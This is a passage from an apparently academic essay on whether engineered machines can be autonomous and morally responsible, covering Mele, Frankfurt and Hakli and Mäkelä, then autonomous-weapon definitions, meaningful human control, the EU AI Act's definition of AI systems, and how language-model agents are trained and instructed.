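A defender of the on-line criterion could reach the same verdict by choosing a longer run. If the run is Beth's whole career, the brainwashing was a drastic intervention during it. This works only because Beth had a career before the brainwashers arrived. Engineers normally give a robot its first goals before it has done anything, so no run of the robot includes their installing those goals.

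### Mele's condition on an agent's past

Mele's condition concerns pro-attitudes, a philosopher's term for values, desires, preferences and other attitudes in favour of something. As Hakli and Mäkelä quote it, an agent authentically possesses a pro-attitude over a period only if nothing compels her to have it, except something she arranged herself. Compulsion in this sense requires the attitude to be "practically unsheddable", meaning that the agent's psychology prevents her from voluntarily creating the conditions in which she could get rid of it or greatly weaken it. If a smoker hires a hypnotist to give her an unshakeable dislike of cigarettes, she arranged the compulsion, so she still meets the condition.

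A person can be unable to shed a value without being compelled, since a mother may be unable to stop loving her children. The trouble in Beth's case is that the brainwashers bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life. Persuasion works through those capacities, so Beth could weigh the dean's reasons, and she rejected them. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* describes a family of views that use bypassing to distinguish manipulated people from others. Mogensen, in *Once More Without Feeling*, lists Mele among several authors who hold that a person is autonomous only if her past is free of certain kinds of manipulation, whatever her present state of mind.

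An agent can therefore get her values from elsewhere and still be autonomous, provided she can give them up. Mele's example is Athena, who is magically created with a full set of beliefs and values but can give up any of them. In *Moral Responsibility*, Mele (2025) repeats his earlier view that, other things being equal, nothing prevents Athena from possessing her values autonomously. He does not claim that such a being is possible.

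In the same paper he defends a narrower condition, which is about responsibility. A person does not act freely, and is not morally responsible for what she does, if four things are true:

1. For years, her values ruled out even wanting to do that kind of thing.
2. She was morally responsible for having those values.
3. Manipulators have just transformed her values radically, without her consent and through no fault of hers, so that the action now attracts her.
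4. The change ensures either that she cannot bring herself to do otherwise, or that she can do so only because of other values that the manipulators gave her, which are radically unlike the ones they erased.

In his example, an exceptionally kind woman who worked hard to become so wakes up one morning with the values of a ruthless killer.

A newly built robot has no long-standing values for anyone to reverse, so this condition leaves its responsibility open. Mele imagines beings in a similar position, which he calls minutelings. Scientists grow a cloned human body, keep it unconscious for years, give it a copy of a normal person's psychology, and wake it for the one minute it can live. Mele is agnostic about whether it would be responsible for a decision it made in that minute. Anyone who wants to use his work against robots must therefore rely on what he wrote in 1995 about authentic values.

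### The argument applied to robots

Hakli and Mäkelä do rely on it. They begin with companies and other groups, which act only through their members. Because the members control their own actions while acting for the group, they assign ultimate responsibility to the members. They concede that robots are different, because a robot can eventually act without continuous human control. If such a robot still lacks autonomy, its history must be the reason.

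They need an extension of Mele's idea, because engineers who write a robot's goals do not bypass any capacities that it already has. Mele supplies one with the example of a devil who creates an agent with certain unsheddable values already in place. The devil bypasses nothing, since his creature had no capacities for control when he made it, but Mele still regards some of its values as compelled. Hakli and Mäkelä think that robots are in the same position. Their argument can be set out in seven steps:

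1. Suppose that engineers build a robot with every capacity that moral agency needs. It is conscious, has emotions, reflects critically on its values and understands the consequences of its actions.
2. An agent is morally responsible only if it is autonomous, at least in some measure.
3. Autonomy depends on how an agent came by its values and capacities, and a value it is compelled to have is not authentically its own.
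4. Engineers must program some pro-attitude into the robot, such as a reward function to maximise, because otherwise it would have no motive to do anything, even to learn.
5. The robot cannot shed that pro-attitude, so it is compelled to have it.
6. The same pro-attitude guides whatever the robot learns later, so learning does not remove the problem.
7. The robot is therefore not autonomous when it acts from such pro-attitudes, which undermines its responsibility for those actions.

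This argument is attractive because engineers cannot answer it by building a better robot. If a philosopher objects that robots lack emotions, an engineer can reply that a later model will have them, but Hakli and Mäkelä already grant that a robot could have emotions.

Hakli and Mäkelä's *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) again appeals to Mele but states the conclusion more firmly. In 2016 they wrote that having all the capacities "may not be enough" and described their aim as finding support for a common intuition. In 2019 they argue that robots, as products of engineering, cannot be autonomous in the sense that matters for responsibility. They add that if robots cannot be moral agents, they also cannot bear part of the responsibility of a team of people and machines.

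Hakli and Mäkelä's treatment of the reward function is open to doubt. A reward function is a formula that scores what a system does, so that a learning procedure can reinforce whatever scored well. It need not be anything the robot values. The evolved Khepera never received its score, and if a robot stops learning before it begins operating, its reward function no longer affects it. The habits that the function helped to form remain. Hakli and Mäkelä could reply that the engineers are responsible for those habits too, but they would have to show separately that the robot cannot shed them.

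### Genes, parents and engineers

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt would reject the claim that history matters to responsibility. He holds a structural view, on which responsibility depends on how a person's attitudes fit together when she acts. In passages that Mele quotes, Frankfurt says that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, and it is well integrated with the rest of her psychology, how she came to have it makes no difference to her responsibility. On this view, Beth would be fully responsible for her new way of life, and a robot with the right attitudes could be responsible too.

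Frankfurt is writing about free action and responsibility, but a similar point applies to autonomy. Hakli and Mäkelä quote Gerald Dworkin's definition of autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and either identify with them or change them. By that definition alone, Beth would also count as autonomous. Structural views are appealing because a person can decide whether her commitments are her own without investigating her childhood. Their serious drawback is that the kind woman given a killer's values would be fully responsible for a murder she committed the next morning, as long as she had no reservations about it.

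Another reply is to accept that history matters but ask why a robot's history is worse than a person's. People do not choose their genes or their parents, and both shape their values. Hakli and Mäkelä anticipate this reply and say that outside shaping does not in itself undermine autonomy, but that some kinds do. They then need to explain why engineering is one of those kinds. This is harder because they accept Mele's point that the source of compulsion need not be an agent, which means that genes can compel just as engineers can. Hardly anyone can shed the aversion to severe pain or the need for company, and these motives guide what a child learns, much as a reward function guides what a robot learns. If having one starting motive that it cannot shed is enough to deprive a robot of autonomy, people lack autonomy too.

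Hakli and Mäkelä tell a story about a soldier's son who adopts his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years, the killing starts to make him uncomfortable, and he gives up almost everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. Hakli and Mäkelä doubt that anyone could tell the same story about a robot. But the son presumably didn't choose the discomfort that started him thinking, so he used one motive he had not chosen to get rid of others.

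A better distinction between upbringing and engineering is that upbringing works partly through the child. Mele imagines Mickey, a nice little boy who is just old enough to be responsible for something. Mickey has already changed his behaviour after learning from its consequences, so he has had a little control over his values. Mele thinks it would be unfair to blame Mickey if manipulators gave him a rascal's values overnight and he was gleefully unkind the next morning. The philosopher Michael McKenna disagrees about such young children. He thinks their starting values are a matter of luck, and that how they acquired them does not affect their first small share of responsibility.

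If Mele is right about Mickey, the relevant difference is in how values are acquired, and an engineer could use either method. She could write a robot's values directly into its program or let them develop slowly from its own successes and failures, which would be much closer to bringing up a child.

The manipulators also destroy Beth's and Mickey's earlier values, whereas a new robot has none to lose. Some of our indignation is probably about that loss. In another of Mele's cases, manipulators implant a belief without overturning the person's values. Phil has believed for years, on philosophical grounds, that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons secretly give him the opposite belief, and the next morning he helps to build a house for charity, as he often does. Mele expects that few readers would deny Phil responsibility for the good deed. Implanting an attitude therefore doesn't always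 undermine responsibility, and Hakli and Mäkelä cannot simply assume that it does so for robots.

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, also treats design as a form of covert manipulation that excuses machines, but allows that a machine might be responsible if its design were weak enough. Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, argues that designed agents can be responsible under all the mainstream theories of responsibility, although some restrict the designer more than others.

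### A zygote assembled on purpose

Mele's zygote argument bears on whether a designer's intentions matter. In a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, a goddess called Diana wants a certain event to occur in thirty years. She works out which zygote would grow into a man who causes the event, and she assembles it atom by atom in a woman's body. The man, Ernie, is ideally self-controlled. Thirty years later he deliberates carefully, judges a certain action best and does it, which causes the event. Diana never interferes with him after making the zygote.

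The argument's first premise is that Ernie is neither free nor responsible, because of how Diana produced him. The second is that his origin does not differ in any relevant way from that of an ordinary person in a deterministic universe. The conclusion is that nobody in such a universe is free or responsible. Mele offers this as a challenge to compatibilists, who think people can be responsible even if determinism is true, but he does not commit himself to the conclusion.

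Suppose an identical zygote forms by chance in a universe without Diana, and the resulting man lives just as Ernie does. If he is responsible and Ernie is not, Diana's intention must make the difference, even though the two men are physically and mentally identical. The philosopher Gary Watson finds this implausible. He argues that if deliberate determination by another agent takes away a person's freedom, determination by nature does too.

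Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias (2017) try to show how design could matter even if the designed agent is just like one produced by chance. They look for the causal source of an action, roughly the earlier factor on which the action depends most reliably across a range of changes in circumstances. Ernie's action depends very reliably on Diana's choice. If she had wanted a different event, she would have built a different zygote, and if Mary had lived somewhere else, Diana would have allowed for that. What Ernie's chance twin does depends less reliably on any single blind cause.

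By this test, the planners of Perseverance's unguarded drive had much more control over the rover's turns than the planners of its record drive. Diana foresees everything Ernie will do, but real engineers foresee much less, and Hakli and Mäkelä acknowledge that learning can make robots behave in ways their designers did not predict.

Bypassing does not explain what is wrong with Ernie, if anything is, because a zygote has no mental capacities to bypass and Ernie formed his values with his own capacities as he grew up. A robot with its goals written into its program is more like the devil's creature than like Ernie. A robot that learns most of its goals is closer to Ernie, though its makers foresee less than Ernie's maker did.

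In Beth's case, by contrast, intention seems to matter very little. *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* discusses cases in which something other than an agent changes a person. Suppose an electrical accident had given Beth exactly the values the dean wanted. Her new values would be just as foreign to her earlier ones, and she would have had just as little say in them. The dean's intention makes him blameworthy, but if Beth is no more autonomous after the accident than after the brainwashing, his intention is not what deprived her of autonomy.

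In *Living Without Free Will* (2001), Derk Pereboom uses four cases to argue that timing does not matter either. In each, a man called Plum decides to kill a woman called White for selfish reasons. In the first case, neuroscientists directly manipulate Plum's thinking as he goes along. In the second, they program him at the start of his life. In the third, his home and community train him rigorously to be selfish, and in the fourth, he is an ordinary person in a deterministic universe. Pereboom finds no relevant difference between each case and the next, and concludes that Plum is not responsible in any of them. Buckareff (2025) denies that the cases threaten compatibilists who base responsibility on the source of an action rather than on the ability to do otherwise.

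One can accept Pereboom's point about timing without accepting his conclusion. If programming Plum a few seconds before he acts can deprive him of responsibility, it is hard to see why programming him forty years earlier could not. The on-line criterion treats the two cases very differently, since only the later programming could fall within a run that begins on the day of the murder.

### Whether a robot could outgrow its goals

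Athena can be autonomous because she can give up any of her values. Hakli and Mäkelä's argument would not apply to a robot that could do the same, whoever wrote its original program. Many writers on the future of AI think a rational machine could not do this. Suppose a robot's final goal, the one it pursues for its own sake, is to win at chess. If it considers replacing that goal, it will evaluate the change by whether it helps it win at chess, and normally it won't.

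In *Fully autonomous AI*, Totschnig argues that this reasoning rests on questionable assumptions about goals and values. He thinks a general AI may well modify its final goal as its understanding of the world develops. He is arguing about what is possible in principle. A commentary with the same title explains that, on his account, the machine's ability to change its goals depends on a complex understanding of those goals, and that its values control the change.

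Engineers might tell a care robot to keep its patients comfortable. At first it takes comfort to mean the absence of pain, but later it notices that patients also dislike boredom and being treated like children. This could count as understanding its old goal better, but if it then helps a patient who wants to walk again, knowing that the exercises will hurt for months, it seems to have acquired a different goal.

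The engineers may have supplied the values that controlled the change, which raises the question of origin again. Wheeler's chapter *Autonomy* says that a fully autonomous agent can take on new pro-attitudes in light of experience and evidence, while aiming to plan its life according to the ones it has. The engineers' values would therefore guide the robot's first revision. The revised values would guide the next one, and after many revisions the robot's values might owe more to its experience than to its engineers. People also have to start from values they did not choose, and even Athena would need some value to give her a reason for dropping another.

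Hakli and Mäkelä are probably right that a robot needs some objective at every moment to do anything, but it doesn't follow that the objective must always be the same. A ship needs a captain throughout a voyage, but the captain can change along the way. To complete their argument, Hakli and Mäkelä would have to show that a robot's objectives could not change in this way, and Totschnig gives some reason to think that they could.

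### A watcher who never steps in

Frankfurt's most famous example reverses Beth's situation. In "Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility" (1969), a man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action. Black would rather not reveal his involvement, so he waits until Jones is about to decide. If he sees that Jones is going to decide against the action, he will make him do it, perhaps with a potion or by manipulating his brain. Jones decides for reasons of his own to do what Black wants, and Black does nothing.

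Frankfurt used the example against the principle that a person is responsible for an action only if he could have done otherwise. Jones could not have done otherwise, because Black would have stopped him. But Black played no part in what happened, so Jones seems just as responsible as he would have been if Black had been absent, and many philosophers agree.

Others ask how Black can know what Jones is about to decide. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, the decision seems to be determined, and anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will deny that Jones is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee the decision, Jones might still decide the other way after Black has chosen not to act, so he has an alternative. Frankfurt's defenders have designed more elaborate examples to avoid this dilemma, and philosophers still argue about whether these examples succeed.

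Whether Jones is autonomous is a separate question. Hakli and Mäkelä cite Joel Feinberg, who distinguishes several meanings of personal autonomy, including actually governing oneself and having the sovereign authority to do so. Jones governs himself when he makes this decision, but he has no effective authority over what he will do, because Black would overrule any decision he disliked. The political philosopher Philip Pettit similarly argues that the slave of a kindly master is unfree even if the master never interferes.

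The table compares the cases over a run that begins after any installation of the person's values. It uses the philosophical version of the design-independence criterion, which concerns goals.

| Person | Who settled the person's values beforehand | Supervision during the run | On-line criterion | Design-independence criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Ann, as far as anyone does | None | Met | Met |
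| Beth | The dean and his brainwashers | None | Met | Not met |
| Ernie | Diana, by choosing the zygote | None | Met | Not met |
| Jones | Jones, as far as anyone does | Constant | Met, if only actual interventions count | Met |

Beth is a counterexample to the on-line criterion only if the criterion is supposed to capture what philosophers mean by autonomy. She would even pass Kim and colleagues' version of the design-independence criterion, which concerns only how an agent reaches a goal, because she decides for herself which arguments to make and which papers to write.

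The Jones case counts against definitions that treat mere supervision as a loss of autonomy, as long as the question is whose decision produced the action. Jones made his own decision, just as a taxi's software decides its turns while a safety driver sits by without intervening. If the question is who has final control, Black and the safety driver matter even when they do nothing.

Supervisors can also be responsible for what happens. *Instrumental Robots* (Köhler, 2020) discusses Sven Nyholm's suggestion that current AI systems have "supervised agency", which Nyholm takes as a reason not to look for responsibility in the machine alone. Black would deserve blame for his plan even though he never had to carry it out, but that would not make Jones less responsible or his decision less his own.

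Hakli and Mäkelä's argument depends on the premise that responsibility requires autonomy, which is plausible only for some kinds of autonomy. A bank clerk who falsifies an account because her manager told her to is responsible for the fraud, even though the goal was the manager's and he stood beside her while she typed. A stray cat finds food and roams without anyone's instructions, but nobody holds it morally responsible for the birds it kills.

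## Two legal definitions: autonomous weapons and the EU AI Act

A government that regulates autonomous machines has to say which machines its rules cover. United States weapons policy bases this mainly on who selects the target. The European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI products, relies more on whether people wrote all of a system's rules.

### Who selects the target

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines a weapon system as autonomous if, after someone activates it, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the 2012 version said "human operator", but that the new version defines an operator as a person, so the meaning hardly changes. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive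 within 90 days and a review every year after that. This section uses the January 2023 definitions.

This definition is close to the on-line criterion, with the run starting at activation. The word "can" refers to an ability, so a weapon that doesn't need an operator meets the definition even if one steps in. The directive also explicitly includes weapons that an operator can override. An operator who watches such a weapon without acting is like Black, who watched Jones, and the weapon counts as autonomous whether or not she is there.

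Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Suppose a pilot selects a ship and fires a homing missile at it. Nobody intervenes after the launch, so the missile passes the on-line criterion, but the directive classes it as semi-autonomous because a person chose the ship beforehand. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons therefore differ in one small part of pre-behavioural supervision, the selection of targets. The classification doesn't depend on who designed the guidance system or how much of the missile's flight they foresaw.

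The directive's phrase is "once activated", and a missile in its rack is not yet searching for a target, so the pilot's choice of target comes before the run. The on-line reading would fit if the run started earlier, when the pilot begins to look for a target, because her choice would then be an intervention during the run.

The operator's choice also has to be fairly exact. A particular flotilla of enemy vessels counts as a specific target group, but a general class of targets, such as a model of tank, does not. A commander who sends a missile to destroy any tank of a certain model in a certain valley has not selected its targets in the directive's sense, so a missile that selects its own target within a set area is autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the early example of the Israeli Harpy drone, which since the early 1990s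 could detect and attack enemy radar transmitters.

The same missile, with the same hardware and software, is semi-autonomous under the directive if operators have chosen one flotilla and follow procedures that make it very likely that only those ships will be within the seeker's reach when it switches on. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the formation scatters before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the commander selected.

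### Mines and three other definitions

A sea mine can wait unattended for weeks. The simplest kind explodes when a ship touches it, and more elaborate kinds respond to a ship's magnetic field or sound. The directive doesn't apply to mines. One likely reason is that mines have long had their own rules, such as a 1907 Hague convention on "automatic submarine contact mines".

Without that exclusion, the directive's definition might well have covered some mines. Once in place, a magnetic mine engages ships without further intervention, so the only doubt is whether it also selects them. The directive defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement. A mine that explodes under any hull identifies very little, rather less than one that waits for the magnetic signature of a large warship.

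The International Committee of the Red Cross defines autonomous weapons as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After a person activates such a weapon, its sensors trigger a strike when they detect something that fits a general "target profile", so the user doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when. A magnetic signature is a crude target profile, and the Red Cross accepts that mines are rudimentary autonomous weapons.

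Britain's Ministry of Defence once set a much higher standard. Its 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft required an autonomous system to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". The system had to choose among courses of action without depending on human oversight, although people might still oversee it. The doctrine called a machine that follows predefined rules "automated". A lieutenant ordered to stop the enemy using a harbour can decide to block the road instead of attacking the ships, because she understands the purpose of the order. Neither a Harpy nor a mine can do anything comparable, so the doctrine would class both as automated.

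The British definition is closer to the design-independence criterion than the other weapons definitions, because it concerns how much the machine works out for itself and allows a supervised machine to count as autonomous. The commander still sets the goal, though. In 2018 a House of Lords committee criticised the definition as out of step with those of other governments. A state that used it could also own weapons that search for their own targets and truthfully deny having any autonomous ones. British rules from 2024 instead place the requirement on people, calling for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

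A group of government experts at the United Nations has been negotiating a text on lethal autonomous weapons for years. A 2025 draft covers weapons that can "identify and/or select, and engage" a target without human intervention in those tasks. Read literally, "and/or" might extend the draft to a homing missile that identifies a ship by itself after a pilot has selected it. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March that international forums had still not agreed on a definition.

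| Definition | Magnetic sea mine | Missile that picks a target within a set area |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Department of Defense | Outside the directive | Autonomous |
| Red Cross | Autonomous, in a rudimentary way | Autonomous |
| British doctrine of 2017 | Automated | Automated |
| UN draft of 2025 | Probably autonomous | Autonomous |

The Red Cross definition and the UN draft come closest to testing only for human supervision while the weapon operates, so they have to count mines as autonomous weapons. Only the British definition excludes simple pre-set devices on principle. The American directive excludes mines by listing them as an exception, which is less elegant but avoids having to decide what counts as understanding.

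### Control that comes before the launch

The directive does not forbid autonomous weapons. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the United States has no rule requiring a human in the loop, although officials and commentators often cite one. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and they can exercise some of that judgment when they plan an attack.

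Human supervision may be stricter in practice than policy requires. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a Pentagon official as saying that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". But the report also describes targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, in which AI systems are expected to initiate actions while people monitor them.

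Many critics of autonomous weapons want a stronger requirement, which they call meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, and argue that a person's presence is not enough. Someone who only presses a button when a light goes on is in the loop, but has too little information to control anything.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven begin with a theory of human responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, a person has the control that responsibility requires if the process behind her action responds to reasons and is her own. If an agoraphobic man sees that he should leave the house to rescue someone but can't, the process behind his behavior doesn't respond well enough to reasons. The process behind a brainwashed woman's action may respond well to reasons,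 but it isn't her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process by which people act, and turn the two requirements into conditions called tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts in its environment. Tracking depends on both what the system does and what it would do in different circumstances. Their example of a failure is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It did well on new pictures only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

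A radar-hunting weapon could fail in the same way. Suppose a commander wants to destroy air-defence radars with a weapon that homes in on any signal in a certain frequency band. If nothing else in the area transmits in that band, the weapon hits only her intended targets. But it would also have attacked a civilian radar on that band, so it responds to the signal and not to her reason for the attack. Engineers could make the weapon track her reason better by improving how it recognises targets, or she could do so by using it only where there are no civilian radars. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this second kind of solution. They suggest that a separate lane could keep a self-driving car under control if it can't deal safely with cyclists.

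Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but she is responsible because she chose to drink.

Neither condition requires anyone to act while the weapon is operating. Designers can build in much of the tracking, and commanders can choose a suitable place and time and learn the weapon's limits before they launch it. A weapon can therefore be autonomous by the directive's definition and still be under human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought in 2018 that existing robots would fail on a real battlefield, where a weapon would have to distinguish civilians who had joined the fighting from those who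 had not. They left open whether later weapons could succeed.

Others disagree about how early the control may come. Peter Asaro holds that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda thinks that a commander who follows NATO's targeting procedures has enough control, because she will either use the weapon only where it does what she intends or be responsible for failing to do so. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a commander can control a weapon from a distance in space and time, but they doubt that the procedures guarantee this, because giving her a duty to know certain things doesn't ensure that she knows them. Before a launch, she might have to judge whether the weapon can obey the laws of war in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software and whether her staff could switch it off.

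Their account explains why autonomy and human control need not be opposites. A sea mine has no autonomy by the British definition, yet it tracks its users' reasons badly, since it could sink a ferry or keep sinking ships after a ceasefire. A weapon that could recognise a ferry would operate with less human input and also do more of what its users wanted.

Control in this sense doesn't make an attack right. If a commander doesn't care about the difference between soldiers and civilians, and for that reason knowingly uses a weapon that can't tell them apart, the weapon is tracking her reasons. It is therefore under human control, and she is guilty of the wrong it does.

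The boundary of the weapon can also be unclear. *Defining Autonomy*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that the legal definition should cover the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as well as the drone that strikes. Suppose such a program proposes a target, an officer approves it after a glance, and a missile flies to it. The missile is semi-autonomous under the directive because an operator selected its target, but a separate program did most of the work of selecting it, as when Claude planned a route for Perseverance.

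### The responsibility gap

The main objection to relying on design is that designers can lose control of what they have made. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that this happens with machines that learn in operation. We normally hold a manufacturer or operator responsible for what a machine does because they can predict and control it. If the machine changes its own rules in operation, nobody can predict its behaviour well enough to be fairly blamed for it.

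Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous aircraft bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. It may be unfair to blame its programmers, because they couldn't foresee everything it would learn and may have warned the air force that it would sometimes choose the wrong target. The commander who sent it didn't choose the target, and the more the aircraft decided for itself, the less fair it is to blame her. Sparrow also thinks we can't hold the aircraft responsible, because nothing we did to it would count as punishment (Hakli and Mäkelä reach the same conclusion by considering where a robot's goals come from). He believes a war can be fought justly only if someone is responsible for such deaths, so he concludes that using these weapons is wrong.

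Sparrow's argument applies only if both kinds of supervision are weak, so that people leave a machine alone and also can't tell beforehand what it will choose. Nobody supervises a contact mine after it is laid, but the people who laid it are clearly responsible if it sinks a ferry, because they knew it would explode under any ship. An on-line definition of autonomous weapons therefore includes many weapons that do not raise Sparrow's problem of who is responsible.

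The work of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggests a reply. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin, because she knew the result would be random. Likewise, a commander who launches a weapon knowing that she can't predict what it will do is responsible for taking that risk. If nobody understands the weapon well enough to know the risk, it fails the tracing condition, and under the principle of meaningful human control nobody should use it.

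They accept that the gap can occur. In one of their examples, the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. Nobody has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility that tracing requires. Better training would close this gap without anyone having to steer the weapon.

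The reply is more convincing about moral blame than about criminal guilt, which usually requires knowledge and intention. A commander who launched an unpredictable aircraft may have been reckless, but she didn't intend to kill men who had surrendered, so a court might convict her of a lesser offence or acquit her. Sparrow could say that this is the gap he was describing. But a court would face the same difficulty with an officer whose careless artillery fire killed prisoners, and hardly anyone concludes that using artillery is always wrong. Unpredictable weapons would make such cases more common, which is a good reason to restrict them, but it doesn't show that nobody is responsible.

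### Autonomy and inference in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which may adapt after deployment. The definition also requires that the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

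Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement and some capability to operate without human intervention. This is an undemanding version of the on-line criterion. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition, which don't bind the courts, interpret it as excluding systems that work only with full manual involvement. Under the guidelines, a program that needs a person to type in every piece of data still has some autonomy if it then produces its answer by itself.

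The Act requires inference as well as autonomy. Without that requirement, it would cover a great deal of ordinary software. Recital 12 excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". It explains inference partly as the capacity to derive a model or an algorithm from data, which simple programs lack.

Suppose a welfare office runs two programs at night, when nobody is in the building. One is a calculator that pays each claimant €600 a month, less half of any earnings above €200. Someone who earned €500 gets €600 − 0.5 × (€500 − €200) = €450. The other is a fraud classifier trained on 50,000 old claims that investigators had marked as honest or fraudulent. It gives each new claim a score between 0 and 1, and suspends payment if the score is above 0.8.

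The on-line criterion doesn't distinguish the two programs, since both work through the night's claims without help and make decisions that affect people's income. But only the classifier is an AI system under the Act. Officials wrote the calculator's entire rule. People also chose the classifier's training data and its threshold of 0.8, but nobody specified how much a recent change of address should add to a claimant's score. The training procedure calculated that amount from the old claims.

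Neither program changes during the night. The Act doesn't require the classifier to keep learning, because its definition states only that a system "may" adapt after deployment. The homing Khepera also learned nothing during its trials.

The distinction has legal consequences. The Act's list of high-risk uses probably covers this classifier, since it includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits. The makers of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it while it is in use. The Act thus decides which systems need on-line supervision partly by how they originated. A mistake in the calculator could cost a family just as much money, but the Act would not apply to it. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, deals with decisions "based solely on automated processing", whoever or whatever produced the rules, so it treats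 the two programs alike.

### Inference without independence from the designer

The inference condition resembles the design-independence criterion, but the two sometimes give different results. Under Recital 12, inference also includes reasoning from knowledge that people have encoded. The Commission's guidelines give the example of early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which used doctors' knowledge, encoded by programmers, to draw conclusions from a patient's symptoms. By Russell and Norvig's standard, such a system has little autonomy because it relies on other people's knowledge, but it can still be an AI system under the Act.

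Conversely, the guidelines exclude some programs whose makers did not specify their behaviour. One is a chess program that looks several moves ahead and rates possible positions using a formula that a person wrote. Its programmer may have no idea what it will play and could easily lose to it. The program meets Kim and colleagues' standard of non-deterministic autonomy about as well as the robot that plans its own route to a destination. The Commission excludes the program because it applies predefined rules and learns nothing from data. Perseverance's ENav, which ranks possible paths and picks the best, looks more like the chess program than the fraud classifier.

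The benefits calculator could also become a borderline case if the office extends it to forty benefits whose rules refer to one another and adds a program that reasons through those rules to find out what each family can claim. Officials still wrote every rule, so Recital 12 seems to exclude the system, but it now resembles the medical expert system, which the guidelines include. The difference is supposed to be between reasoning to a conclusion and merely executing operations, but a computer reasons by executing operations. The Commission accepts that nobody can draw up a complete list of which systems are included or excluded, and that each system needs its own assessment.

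The guidelines further blur the distinction by describing autonomy and inference as going hand in hand. They say a system has some independence if a person has not "explicitly and exactly specified" its output. It isn't obvious whether officials specified the €450, because they wrote the formula that produces it but nobody wrote down that figure for that claimant. If they did specify it, the calculator lacks autonomy as well as inference, and the Act's notion of autonomy is no longer purely on-line.

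### What each text needs the word for

The American directive uses the word "autonomous" to help identify weapons that need special approval. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised autonomous ones, such as those that defend a crewed ship against incoming missiles. Classifying weapons by the human's role suits a directive about who decides on the use of force. Whether a person chose the target doesn't depend on whether programmers wrote the rules for recognising a radar or a network learned them. That difference does affect how the military should test the weapon, and the directive has separate requirements for testing AI.

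The AI Act's definition has to pick out a class of products, and its aim, according to Recital 12, is to separate AI from simpler traditional software. Officials can check the benefits calculator by reading its formula and comparing it with the law. They can't check the classifier this way, because its rule is spread over thousands of numbers that nobody chose individually. This difference is a good reason to regulate the two programs differently, even if both run unattended.

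Neither definition would suit the other's purpose. If the Pentagon used the AI Act's test, a radar-hunting drone with only hand-written rules would not need special review, while a missile with a trained image recogniser would need it even if a pilot had chosen the target ship. If the EU asked only whether a system could finish its task without further human intervention, a calculator and a spreadsheet that updated itself overnight would both count as AI systems.

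## Language-model agents: training, instructions and approvals

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. Nobody writes out the rules it follows, so it easily meets the AI Act's inference condition. It becomes an agent when connected to tools that let it run programs, edit files or send messages. People influence such an agent at many more points than a missile or a fraud classifier. Much of this influence reaches the agent as ordinary text, which makes preparation hard to tell from intervention.

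### One bug, from training to review

Suppose a programmer notices that the invoices page shows some overseas customers the wrong date, and she asks a coding agent to fix the dates. Other people have already done most of what will shape the agent's work.

The model's developer began with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing and computer code. Most of its knowledge of programming comes from this stage. The people who wrote that material contributed without knowing it, and a volunteer who explained time zones on a web forum years ago may have helped the model fix the invoices. The developer then fine-tuned the model. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. In another, the developer writes down principles and a model judges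 answers by them.

The company that sells the agent adds standing instructions, which the model receives before each of the programmer's requests. The company might instruct the model to explain its changes briefly and never to delete a file without permission.

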